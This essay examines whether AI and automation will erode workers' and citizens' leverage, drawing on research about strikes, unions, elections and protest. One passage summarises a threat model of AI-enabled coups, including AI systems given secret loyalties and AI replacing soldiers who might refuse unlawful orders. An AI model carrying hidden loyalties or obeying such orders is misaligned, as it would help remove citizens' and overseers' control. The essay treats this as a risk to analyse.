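Each member struck for 60 hours, which disrupted the production lines for 120 hours because the factories run two shifts. Industry estimates put the damage at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales (Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, gave a lower figure of more than 1 trillion won. These figures amount to about 25 to 58 million won ($18,000 to $42,000) in lost sales per union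 member, each of whom gave up 60 hours of pay. Lost sales are much larger than lost profit, and Hyundai can make up some of the cars later, but workers whom robots could already replace could not have caused losses on anything like this scale.

The workers did well on money, with a rise in basic pay, a bonus worth 400 per cent of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares in the company. The union estimated the gains at around 40 million won per member, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). Hyundai also dropped ten legal cases seeking damages or asset seizures from the union.

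They won much less on robots. Hyundai promised to share information about new technology and to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028, about one for every 80 union members. None of the reports of the deal mention the job guarantee. Hyundai also got the union to agree that AI and robotics are essential to the company's survival.

Hyundai paid to end the strike but kept its freedom to replace the strikers later. That makes sense for an employer that expects its workers' leverage to fall, but it is worrying for the workers, who may never have a better chance to get the guarantee. We can't tell how hard the union pushed for it, because the dispute also covered pay, retirement and the return of sacked workers. Members approved the result with 61.55 per cent of the vote, and many of them may have preferred cash now to protection from a robot that is due to start work in 2028, on another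 continent.

Workers at Solid State Books, a bookshop in Washington, D.C., got a stronger promise on paper. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* reports that their three-year contract, approved in 2026, allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace or displace them. The contract covers seven people. A bookshop with no plans to automate gives up very little by agreeing, whereas Hyundai would have given up a central part of its strategy. The wording of a clause is therefore weak evidence of a union's leverage unless we also know what the employer gave up.

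News organisations fall somewhere in between. Journalists at Reuters authorised a strike in November 2026 after a year of talks. *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that they reached a tentative deal in December with a 12 per cent pay rise and limits on AI. At the newspaper group McClatchy, the journalists' union is campaigning for AI rules in its contract. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, recounts that a union member in Tacoma found a colleague's feature republished in a choppier form without his byline. The company had run the piece through an AI tool that repackages articles. Such a tool could also help fill a newspaper during a strike, at least while there are old stories to rewrite.

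Some employers have agreed to consult workers without a fight over a particular machine. The American health provider Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of its unions reached an agreement that gives workers a say in decisions about AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* presents the agreement as a model. Consultation is useful when both sides want the technology to work well, but it protects jobs only if workers can also say no, and their ability to do that depends on what happens when they strike.

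### What robots have already done to unions

The individual disputes we hear about are a biased sample because they tend to be dramatic. To find a broader pattern, Balcázar compared how many industrial robots arrived in 412 US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014 with what happened to unions there.

Simply comparing districts would be misleading, because firms might buy robots to escape strong unions, or avoid places where unions would resist. Balcázar therefore estimated each district's exposure to robots from its industries in 1970 and how quickly those industries adopted robots in five European countries, neither of which local unions could have influenced. For example, a district that made cars in 1970 would count as highly exposed if European car makers bought a lot of robots.

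He found that one extra robot per thousand workers each year reduced the number of union members in a district by 2.6 per cent, or about 700 people. The share of workers in unions fell by 0.07 percentage points, while the national share was falling by about 0.3 points a year. Members of Congress also became 1.2 percentage points less likely to vote as the unions wished in his main estimate, and 1.8 points less likely when he accounted for earlier strikes and bargaining. So robots seem to weaken organised labour in politics as well as in the factory.

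Robots had no significant effect on the number of workers who went on strike. Unions could still have lost leverage, because a worker who expects to lose won't strike, and an employer who expects to lose will settle. Balcázar thinks workers in automating industries kept making deals, but on worse terms. His data do not cover how often strikes succeeded, which we would most like to know.

He gives an example from American manufacturing in the late 1970s and 1980s. Unions mostly did not oppose new machines and instead accepted lower wages and benefits to prevent closures. The savings helped firms pay for more robots, which reduced the need for workers and left the unions weaker at the next negotiation. This is the kind of reinforcing loop that worries Kulveit and colleagues, on the scale of an industry.

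Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in Europe. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* combines survey and census data to estimate union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. When a region's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, the share of its workers in unions fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Membership fell because jobs moved from factories to places such as shops, hotels and care homes, where unions had always been weak. The study found no clear evidence that membership fell within the industries that used the most robots.

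This suggests that the workers who kept their factory jobs also kept their unions. Balcázar, by contrast, thinks robots give employed workers less reason to join. If the European researchers are right, unions could in principle recover by organising growing industries, though their summary for IZA World of Labor, *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, explains that small workplaces and high staff turnover make this difficult. Recovery would also require industries that grow because machines can't do the work, and AI may leave fewer of those.

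Becher and Stegmueller, in *Machines Against Workers?*, found that the effect of robots on unions differs significantly across 722 local labour markets in the US. An estimate from car factories shouldn't be assumed to apply to hospitals or newsrooms.

Balcázar also found no effect on public-sector unions, whose members did work that industrial robots could not do. AI can draft letters, process claims and check tax returns, so these unions may be much more exposed to it than they were to robots.

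### Why American unions disagree about AI

American unions show that many people who still have leverage don't want to use it against AI, although the dependence claim assumes they do.

Data centres have given construction workers much-needed work in a bad market. Without them, private non-residential construction spending in June 2026 would have been down nearly 8 per cent on a year earlier (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). In Northern Virginia, a local branch of the electricians' union has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. A coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026, and construction unions have fought proposals to pause data centre building.

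After an official of the Virginia electricians' branch defended data centres in the *New York Times*, the president of the union for office and professional employees replied in the *Guardian* that unions should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and opposes a national pause on data-centre construction. As a result, the leaders of the labour movement have stayed out of a cause popular enough to win local ballots in November.

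The crude formula from earlier defined pressure as how badly people want to resist multiplied by how much leverage they have. The electricians have a lot of leverage over AI, since nobody can train a model in an unfinished building, but they don't want to resist. The office workers do, but they may be among the easiest to replace. So a counter-force can fail even if AI hasn't eroded anyone's leverage, because the people who have leverage may not be the ones who want to resist.

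The construction workers' interests could change. A data centre needs far more people to build it than to run it, so their jobs will last only as long as the building boom. If it ends, the electricians may be more willing to join a campaign against AI, but AI companies will also need them less. Mills Rodrigo adds that AI companies have pushed up the stock market, which ties workers' financial futures to AI's success. That would give even workers whose jobs are threatened a reason to hesitate to oppose AI.

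Unions also tend to protect their own members first. A German telecommunications union negotiated an agreement that automation would reduce subcontracting before it affected employees, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*. This protects the employees but passes the first losses to people outside the agreement. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, argues from two American cases between 1950 and 1975 that the mix of occupations in a union decides whether it opposes automation or accommodates it. If so, which occupations a union includes could matter as much as how angry its members are.

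### Can the law give workers their power back?

Many union supporters think the problem is the rules of bargaining, and that governments can change them. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labour movement, argues that blaming AI for inequality distracts from the root cause, employers' excessive power. Its *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November, points out that unions have already won protections against surveillance and displacement. It urges Congress to pass laws such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organise and harder for employers to punish workers who do. The Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) also calls for labour reform as a counterweight to the AI industry.

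Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most people facing AI at work have no union contract to which they could add a clause about AI. Many of them still have plenty of structural power but have never organised to use it. A hospital in 2026, for example, can't run without its nurses, though that may change by 2040.

But most of these reforms strengthen associational power, and they help most where structural power still exists. The PRO Act would forbid employers to permanently replace strikers with other workers, but it would not require them to turn off software that does the strikers' jobs. In the invented factory, better law could bring more workers out on strike, protect them from dismissal and perhaps give them a larger strike fund, but the employer could still wait out the strike if machines sustained 90 per cent of output. Stronger unions may also give firms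 another reason to automate, because they make labour more expensive and strikes more likely.

Other proposals would give workers power that doesn't depend on stopping production. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, calls for laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with staff about it. It also proposes putting workers on company boards and creating a levy to fund training and representation for people who move between jobs. A worker with a vote on the board has some influence over a decision to automate even if a strike would achieve nothing. If the law gave staff a veto, they could in theory keep it even after machines could do all their work.

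These rights would last only as long as a government was willing to enforce them. A company that wanted to remove workers from its board could lobby to change the law instead of having to defeat them in a strike, and Balcázar's results suggest that legislators listen to unions less as robots spread. Governments have used their power against strikers before, at Wapping and in the air traffic controllers' dispute.

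Unions could use their leverage while they still have it to get laws that protect them later, as the dockworkers used a strike to keep out machines that would have weakened their next strike. A law can outlast a contract, and repealing it takes effort, especially if voters like it. But workers who can no longer win a strike would depend on politicians still needing their votes and on officials carrying out what those politicians decide.

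## What makes a government obey an election once it no longer needs its citizens' work?

Sceptics expect politicians to go on protecting workers who can no longer win a strike, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and humans would own. They anticipate the complaint that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment, and answer that "humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Voters could, for example, ban AI from critical sectors or let an AI-run company grow only as it builds a record of trustworthy behaviour.

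They are right about the law. But a president who loses an election by two million votes still commands the army the next morning, and he needs a reason to leave. Elections can still bind a government after automation only if that reason doesn't ultimately depend on people's work.

### Counting heads instead of fighting

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski defended the view that democracy is just a system in which competitive elections choose the rulers. He thought even that was close to a miracle, because it means people with guns obey people without them.

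Part of his explanation is that parties expect to take turns. He asks us to imagine that a coin toss decides who governs. The losers could rebel, but they do better by waiting if they have a good enough chance of winning next time. The winners could refuse to toss the coin again, but then the losers would fight.

This works only if a party's chances at the polls roughly match its chances in a fight. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006, a working paper published in final form in 2011) gives the exact condition for a simple two-party version. Suppose a fight for permanent control would destroy 30 per cent of the value of governing. A party with an even chance of winning the fight can expect half of the remaining 70 per cent, or 35 per cent. It will therefore accept elections if it expects to win at least 35 per cent of them. The same goes for its rival, so elections survive as long as each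 party's chance of winning them is between 35 and 65 per cent.

If one party had an army of drones that would win the fight 95 times out of 100, it could expect 66.5 per cent of the value by fighting, so it would tolerate elections only if it won about two in three. If taking over with the drones destroyed only 5 per cent of the value, the party would insist on winning at least 90 per cent of elections, and voters could keep their elections only by almost always voting for it.

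Przeworski also explains why we vote instead of tossing coins. He describes voting as "flexing muscles". If everyone is equally strong, a 60 per cent vote for one side shows which side would win a war, so the losers learn not to start one. The winners learn who would resist them if they grabbed too much.

He concedes that this stops working once fighting becomes a job for professionals with advanced weapons, because the number of votes no longer predicts who would win, though he thinks elections still reveal who would mutiny and against what. This is a large concession, but it doesn't obviously strengthen the case for worry, since headcounts have been a poor guide to military strength since at least the invention of the machine gun and many democracies have survived anyway. Either governments obey elections for some reason other than the balance of forces, or votes still indicate that balance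 because soldiers have families who vote.

### A date that everyone knows

Fearon thinks the coin-toss account of elections doesn't explain why citizens need them. If citizens can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening to revolt, they could use the same threat to demand good government directly.

Fearon argues that citizens learn from elections when to revolt. In his model, a ruler divides a country's income between herself and the citizens each year. She loses power if enough people protest at once, but people lose something by protesting, and nobody wants to protest alone. Each citizen knows how the ruler has treated him but not how she has treated the others. If she robs one village, the others may not hear of it, or may not know whether anyone else has heard. Fearon finds that when small protests go unnoticed, citizens who remain peaceful get nothing.

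An election helps citizens coordinate a revolt because everyone knows its date. If the ruler cancels the vote or refuses to leave after losing, all the citizens find out together, and each knows that the others have found out too. The vote count also combines what each citizen privately knows about how the ruler has treated them. The ruler holds the election because she expects a revolt if she doesn't.

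Suppose the country's income is £100 million a year and the ruler values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. If she steals everything, she gets £100 million once and then loses office. A permanent income of £10 million a year is worth the same to her, so the citizens can hold her to that and keep the other £90 million each year.

Groups also need enough at stake to make protest worthwhile. With the same discounting, a group will join a revolt only if its yearly benefit from good government is at least a ninth of what protesting would cost it. Suppose ten groups each get £9 million a year from good government. If protesting would cost a group £18 million in lost wages and prison time, it needs only £2 million a year to make revolt worthwhile. If facial recognition and mass arrests raise the cost to £180 million, each group needs £20 million. There isn't enough money to give all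 ten that much, so together they no longer pose a threat. The ruler may then share the income with only the few groups that could bring her down by themselves. Fearon observes that many dictatorships work like this, with the army and big landowners doing well and everyone else getting nothing.

Elections help citizens coordinate against a ruler, but they don't supply the force to remove her. Fearon assumes that some number of protesters is enough to do that. If machines guard the ruler, that number might be larger than the population. Citizens could then all see at once that an election had been stolen and still be unable to unseat her.

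Fearon worries more about subtle cheating. A ruler who bans one opponent, buys a television station and pads the vote in a few districts never gives people an obvious moment to rise up. Independent observers can make fraud easier to see. According to research Fearon cites, the incumbent in Armenia's 2003 presidential election did almost 6 per cent worse in the first round at polling stations with observers. AI could make it harder again to tell whether fraud happened, if anyone can produce a convincing video of ballot-stuffing that never took place.

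### Norms, courts and rivals

Most politicians who lose elections don't seem to compare military strength before they concede. They may think it would be wrong to stay, or staying may never occur to them. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview by the European Center for Populism Studies, Przeworski himself calls the possibility of choosing who governs "an extraordinarily strong value to which people adhere". If elections last because people hold this value, a government might obey them even when it needs nothing from its citizens.

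Fearon is doubtful. He notes that liberal thinkers since Locke have not relied on virtuous leaders, because power is too tempting. Bitter competition can also persuade almost any party that it is right to keep the other side out of office.

Norms may matter most among the people a leader has to rely on. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Staff barricaded the doors, a crowd gathered outside and lawmakers climbed over fences to get in. Within three hours, all 190 lawmakers present had voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he hadn't done it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

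Law and conscience both mattered that night, but their effect depended on people who were in a position to refuse. The court had no troops, and its ruling took effect because officials, police and soldiers treated it as binding. So norms can give a government a reason other than fear to obey an election, but they may still depend on humans doing certain jobs.

Habit also helps keep governments obedient to elections. People in an old democracy expect each other to accept the result, much as drivers expect each other to keep to one side of the road, and nobody works out each time whether a coup would succeed. This habit could outlast the conditions that created it, but it would offer little protection once someone broke it and got away with it.

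Powerful people may also want elections for their own reasons. Bidner and Francois (2014) model countries that become democratic purely through dealings among their ruling elites, without redistributing anything to voters or representing them. Autocrats have good reason to fear other members of the elite, whose coups removed three-quarters of the autocrats who lost power irregularly between 1875 and 2004, excluding foreign interventions. A government that no longer needed workers might therefore keep holding elections to settle quarrels among generals or AI companies. This is only mildly reassuring, because elections held for elites' benefit don't have to do much for anyone else.

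In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) traces limits on power to a similar source. Even an autocrat accepts some rules because he needs willing helpers. A leader needs captains to fight for him, and they fight only if they trust him to reward them after he wins. If he could safely cheat them one at a time, few would join him. He does better by gathering them in a court, where they will all hear if he cheats one of them and can desert him together.

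Robot soldiers need maintenance, but a ruler doesn't have to promise them anything. With enough of them he could do without the court, though he would have to trust whoever builds and updates them. Those engineers might take over the captains' role, and there would be far fewer engineers than there were captains.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although the new voters were likely to tax the rich. They did, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite gave way because it feared a revolution.

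Acemoglu (2026) gives a simple version of their model in the lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*. A rich elite receives a share θ (theta) of the country's income, and the citizens receive the remaining 1 − θ. A revolt would permanently destroy a share μ (mu) of output and leave the citizens with the remaining 1 − μ. The citizens therefore gain from revolting when θ is greater than μ.

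In an imaginary country that produces £100 a year, the elite gets £60 and the citizens get £40. A revolt would destroy £45 and leave the citizens with £55, so they have a reason to revolt.

The elite could offer the citizens another £20 a year, which would take them to £60. But the citizens can organise a revolt only in some years, and in the others the elite has no reason to pay. If they can threaten a revolt in half of all years, the promise is worth only £10 a year on average, which takes them to £50. They would get £55 by revolting, so they reject the offer.

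If the elite gives the citizens the vote, the citizens can keep power that they would otherwise have only briefly. They can set the tax themselves and collect the £20 in quiet years as well, so they get £60 a year and no longer want to revolt.

Acemoglu considers whether fear of a later revolt might make the elite keep its promise. That fear makes larger promises believable, but the elite will still break them if the next threat is far enough away.

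Oddly, the model implies that citizens who can threaten a revolt more often are less likely to get the vote, because the constant threat makes promises to them believable. When the threat is rare, they demand something permanent. If they could threaten a revolt in nine years out of ten, the promise would be worth £18 a year, and they would accept the resulting £58 without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

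The elite can also use force. Suppose repression costs it a share κ (kappa) of its income in each year that the citizens threaten to revolt. If κ is 0.8 and the citizens threaten to revolt in half of all years, repression costs £24 a year on average. Democracy costs the elite only £20, so it gives people the vote. If κ is 0.1, repression costs only £3 a year, so the elite uses force instead.

Some evidence supports the theory. After the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, governments in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. They seem to have acted on what they saw happening to their neighbours.

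Historians and economists have other explanations for why the vote was extended. Elites may have come to believe in it, one faction may have wanted new voters on its side, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably played a part, especially in giving women the vote, but they think fear of revolution mattered most in extending it to the poor. Acemoglu's slides also mention a theory that factory owners gained from wider voting rights because they wanted educated workers. If machines did the work, that motive would disappear even faster than the fear of revolution.

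### How AI changes the bargain

AI could make people much keener to revolt. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, the political scientist Boix (2023) considers a future in which machines can replace all human labour, so that the main economic divide is between people who own capital and people who don't. Suppose the elite's share in the imaginary country rises from £60 to £90. The citizens are left with £10, and a successful revolt would still give them £55, so they would gain £45 from it instead of £15.

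But the model assumes that every revolt succeeds. If automated police cut the chance of success to one in ten, and failed rebels end up with nothing, a revolt is worth £5.50 on average. That is less than the £10 the citizens already have, so they don't revolt even though the prize has tripled.

Greater inequality also makes the elite more willing to use force, because it has more to lose from an election. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges at middling levels of inequality. Citizens have no reason to threaten a revolt when inequality is very low, and the elite would rather repress them than let them vote when it is very high. AI that widened inequality and made repression cheaper would give the elite more reason to use force.

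Automation could raise or lower the share of the economy that a revolt destroys. Strikes and street battles can ruin an ordinary economy, but robots might keep working for whoever seized them, which would make revolt more attractive. If rebels had to wreck the data centres to win, however, they might be left with very little.

More hopefully, Boix points out that AI might make machines so cheap that almost anyone could set up an automated workshop, which would spread income from capital more widely. He also argues that rich people mind taxes less as they get richer, since each extra pound matters less to them. At some point, fighting democracy hurts them more than losing an election does. This argument is good if the wealthy elite mainly cares about its standard of living, but weaker if it wants power.

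### Losing the vote is different from never having had it

Pessimists can also support this theory with history. States have existed for about five thousand years, and most of them have been dictatorships. Some Greek cities were fairly democratic, but only for a couple of centuries. Modern democracy spread at about the same time as industry, and the two may be connected. Industrialisation brought people together in cities, where they could form threatening crowds. Governments came to rely on mass armies of ordinary men, and employers came to rely on workers who could read. Factories were also harder to divide up than farmland, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth. If automation reverses most of these changes, democracy may prove temporary.

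Widespread democracy has a short record. Boix reports that in 1914 only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections in which all men could vote. That share rose to 42 per cent, or 28 countries, after the First World War, but only 13 democracies remained by 1940. The share levelled off at around 60 per cent in the early 2000s.

However, a two-century trend is hard to draw conclusions from. Some trends that old have reversed, but the spread of Christianity and Islam has lasted far longer, and the pessimists don't count how often such trends survive. Thousands of years of poor farming societies may also be weak evidence about rich countries with high literacy.

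A more basic objection is that Acemoglu and Robinson explain why elites gave people the vote, whereas elites today would have to take it away. Britain's rulers in 1832 could have kept most people out of politics by doing nothing, but their successors would have to cancel elections that people expect, against parties, courts and newspapers that already exist. The electoral calendar, which Fearon thinks helps people coordinate a revolt, is also already in place.

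Democracies in rich countries have rarely collapsed. Przeworski reported in 1999 that a democracy with an average income below $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years, and one with an income between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. No democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its average income was $6,055 in 1985 prices. In 2023 Boix still saw little evidence of democracies collapsing in developed countries, despite growing polarisation and distrust.

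The link between wealth and stable democracy is probably the sceptics' best evidence. If AI makes countries richer, it might also make their elections safer. But countries have usually become rich by putting their people to work, so we can't easily tell whether the wealth or the work has protected democracy. Boix notes that rich dictatorships are mainly oil exporters. Their governments got rich without needing much work from most of their citizens, so the dependence claim would lead us to expect dictatorship there.

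Elections can also survive without deciding much. Acemoglu describes a second model, also developed with Robinson, in which a small elite can spend money on lobbying, bribery or private force. Suppose democracy gives citizens an advantage of 10 units of power. The elite has a lot at stake, so it buys another 10 units and gets its way as often as before. Democracy makes a difference in this model if it limits what the elite's money can buy. If AI made political influence cheaper for the elite, the elite would win more often, and election results might matter less and less even if the government obeyed them.

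### The people who carry out orders

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Gene Sharp argued that rulers' power comes entirely from the obedience of the people they rule, above all the officials, police and soldiers who carry out their orders.

Sharp's argument works only when refusal spreads faster than a ruler can find replacements, so a few refusals are rarely enough. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government put him on trial and sent other units, which killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

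This suggests a correction to the dependence claim, because elections rely mainly on the work of soldiers, police officers, judges and vote counters. If AI replaced every accountant and lorry driver but left these jobs to humans, votes might keep most of their force even though most people's labour was worth nothing. Voters could insist on keeping humans in these jobs while they still have the power to do so. Conversely, if a country automated its security forces first, its government could feel free to ignore elections even with full employment.

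Tom Davidson is fairly relaxed about slow erosion but much more worried about this second danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a coup plotter's need for human supporters. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys, or keep the most capable AI for a small group that uses it to plan a takeover. A coup could happen far more quickly than gradual disempowerment, but it would exploit the same loss of human leverage. The risk depends heavily on whether AI systems would refuse unlawful orders.

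Governments in 2026 still need a great many people in order to use force. In the war in Ukraine, drones came to cause a large share of the casualties, yet both armies still struggled to find enough soldiers. Police can use facial recognition to identify people who attended a march, but officers still have to arrest them.

But technology can help a ruler even if it doesn't replace all the police. A ruler who needs 100,000 officers has to recruit from ordinary families, and many of the recruits will have relatives among the protesters. If software lets 5,000 officers do the same work, he can choose the most loyal, pay them ten times as much and still halve the wage bill. Sharp's threat of refusal would therefore weaken long before software replaced every officer.

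There is already evidence that AI helps governments control protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared political unrest across China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

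The purchases also helped the companies that made the technology to innovate. MIT News describes a cycle in which AI quells dissent and the purchases prompted by dissent fund better AI. Protest gives the government a reason to buy tools that make the next protest harder, which creates a reinforcing loop rather than the balancing one the sceptics expect.

The study covers a one-party state with a very large police force, where the cameras helped human officers rather than replacing them. It shows that AI can reduce unrest well before it replaces most people's work, so protest can become harder while the government still needs its citizens' work. The study doesn't show whether an elected government could use the same tools to ignore a lost election.

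Protest movements have also been failing more often around the world. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that more than 40 per cent of nonviolent mass campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in each decade from the 1960s until about 2010. The success rate peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s, but since 2010 it has been below 34 per cent. Violent campaigns have done much worse, with a success rate of about 8 per cent.

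Governments have become better at dividing and tracking their opponents, but the decline began before AI was much use to the police, and Chenoweth emphasises changes in the movements themselves. At their peak, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. Social media makes it easy to gather a crowd quickly, without the months of organising that used to hold a movement together when the arrests began. More campaigns also have a violent fringe, which frightens off potential supporters and gives the police an excuse to crack down.

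Movements have also come to rely more on marches and less on strikes and other mass non-cooperation. A government can tolerate even a very large march if everyone goes back to work afterward, so some of the decline may come from people not using leverage they still have.

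## Do governments serve people they do not need?

If people's influence over a government came mostly from their work, governments would neglect anyone whose work they could easily do without. Researchers have measured how some groups with little economic bargaining power fared under their governments.

### Votes for people with little else

In the 1990s almost every adult in Brazil had the right to vote, but many struggled to fill in the ballot. In 1998, a voter in the state of São Paulo had to choose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature. Voters using paper ballots had to write down a name or a five-digit number, with only written instructions to help. In Brazil, 23 per cent of adults couldn't read or write a simple note. About a quarter of paper ballots were blank or invalid.

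Brazil's electoral court then introduced a voting machine with a keypad like a telephone's. The machine displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed an invalid number. There weren't enough machines for everyone in 1998, so the court sent them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters.

*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Towns just above it had the machines but were otherwise much like towns just below it. Roughly 90 per cent of votes were valid in the towns with machines, compared with about 78 per cent in the towns without them. There was no such gap in 1994, when every town used paper, or in 2002, when every town used machines. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate.

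Fujiwara compared states to find out whether politicians responded. States where most voters lived in large towns gained most of their newly effective voters in 1998, and the others caught up in 2002. Health spending followed the same pattern, growing faster in the first group and then in the second. He estimates that making the votes of about a tenth of the electorate count raised state health spending by 34 per cent over eight years. Poorer Brazilians rely on public health care, while many richer ones pay for private treatment.

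Mothers who had not finished primary school also saw doctors and nurses more often during pregnancy and had fewer underweight babies. More educated mothers showed no such improvement, which makes it unlikely that health was simply improving everywhere.

A group usually wins the vote when it is already gaining strength, so it is hard to tell whether the vote or the strength brings the benefits that follow. These Brazilians hadn't threatened anyone. The electoral court wanted faster and cheaper counting, and the machine's head designer called the fall in invalid votes a surprise. Once their votes began to count, their governments started to spend more on them, even though their place in the economy hadn't changed. This is good evidence that votes have some effect of their own.

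The estimates of valid votes apply to towns near the cutoff, and the spending results rest on only 27 states. A more serious limit is that Brazil introduced the voting machines when officials, judges and soldiers already upheld election results. In parts of Rio de Janeiro and Alagoas, the army guarded the election staff. So the study measures what a vote can do when other people enforce it.

### Who protected the vote?

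The American South shows what happens when that enforcement starts and stops. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy tests that seven southern states had used to keep Black citizens from voting. *Valuing the Vote* (Picker 2012), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that in every southern state, more than half of Black adults had registered by 1967. In Mississippi, fewer than 8 per cent had been registered just before the Act.

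Cascio and Washington (2014), whose study Picker summarises, tested whether public money went to the places that gained voters. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations, before and after the Act, in southern states with and without literacy tests. A national programme that sent more money to Black communities everywhere would have shown up in both groups of states, so the comparison would have cancelled it out.

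Where literacy tests had ended, turnout and state funding both rose more in counties with larger Black populations. State transfers per person rose by 0.57 per cent for each extra percentage point of Black residents, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015). Transfers per person in a county that was 30 per cent Black would therefore have risen by about 17 per cent relative to those in an all-white county.

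But Black men in the South had voted before, in large numbers from 1867, when federal troops occupied the region. After the troops stopped protecting them, white southerners used violence and fraud to keep them from the polls, and from 1890 state governments added poll taxes and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The economist Suresh Naidu found in 2012 that the poll taxes and literacy tests cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, with no significant effect on white schools.

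Throughout this period, white landowners badly needed Black workers, and several states passed laws to stop recruiters from hiring them away. Black workers lost the vote anyway, and regained it only when the federal government was willing to enforce the law. This counts against the view that useful workers will automatically have political power. But it should also worry the sceptics, because it shows that millions of people can lose the vote within a few years once nobody with enough power defends it.

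Black southerners had some economic leverage by the 1960s. They had boycotted buses and shops, and millions had moved to northern cities where they could vote. So the Voting Rights Act resulted partly from leverage, even if votes brought about the spending that followed.

American women also gained the vote when relatively few of them did paid work. States granted it at different times before a constitutional amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. *Women’s Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) found that legislators changed how they voted immediately after suffrage laws passed, and that local spending on public health jumped. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that hygiene could prevent, which strengthens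 the case that the campaigns were responsible.

But these gains depended on what politicians expected women to do with their votes. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave states money for the health of mothers and babies. Moehling and Thomasson (2012) found in *The Political Economy of Saving Mothers and Babies* that the timing of women's suffrage briefly affected which states took part, but did not affect public health spending after the programme ended in 1929.

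The historian Sarah Case offers a likely reason in UC Santa Barbara's *Suffrage and Beyond*. Women were powerful lobbyists while politicians feared how they might vote, but lost some of that power when the expected women's vote didn't materialise. Politicians have little reason to court people whose votes they don't expect to change.

Women were also not dispensable in the sense relevant to the dependence claim. They raised children and ran households, and most lived with men who had jobs and votes. Moehling and Thomasson describe in *Votes for Women* how suffragists also allied with other social movements to pressure legislators.

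In each of these cases, people with little bargaining power had protectors who had more. That could be true after automation too, if the police and courts still consist of people who believe in elections. But if AI weakens everyone at once, there may be nobody left to protect people the way the federal government did in Mississippi.

### Why pensioners do so well

Pensioners are perhaps the sceptics' best example. They do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians are afraid of them.

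In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that older Americans owe much of their political power to Social Security, the public pension created in 1935. The pension gave them an income, free time and a strong reason to pay attention to politics. As it grew, they became much more active relative to younger people. Richer citizens usually take more part in politics, but poorer pensioners were especially active in defending Social Security because they depended on it most.

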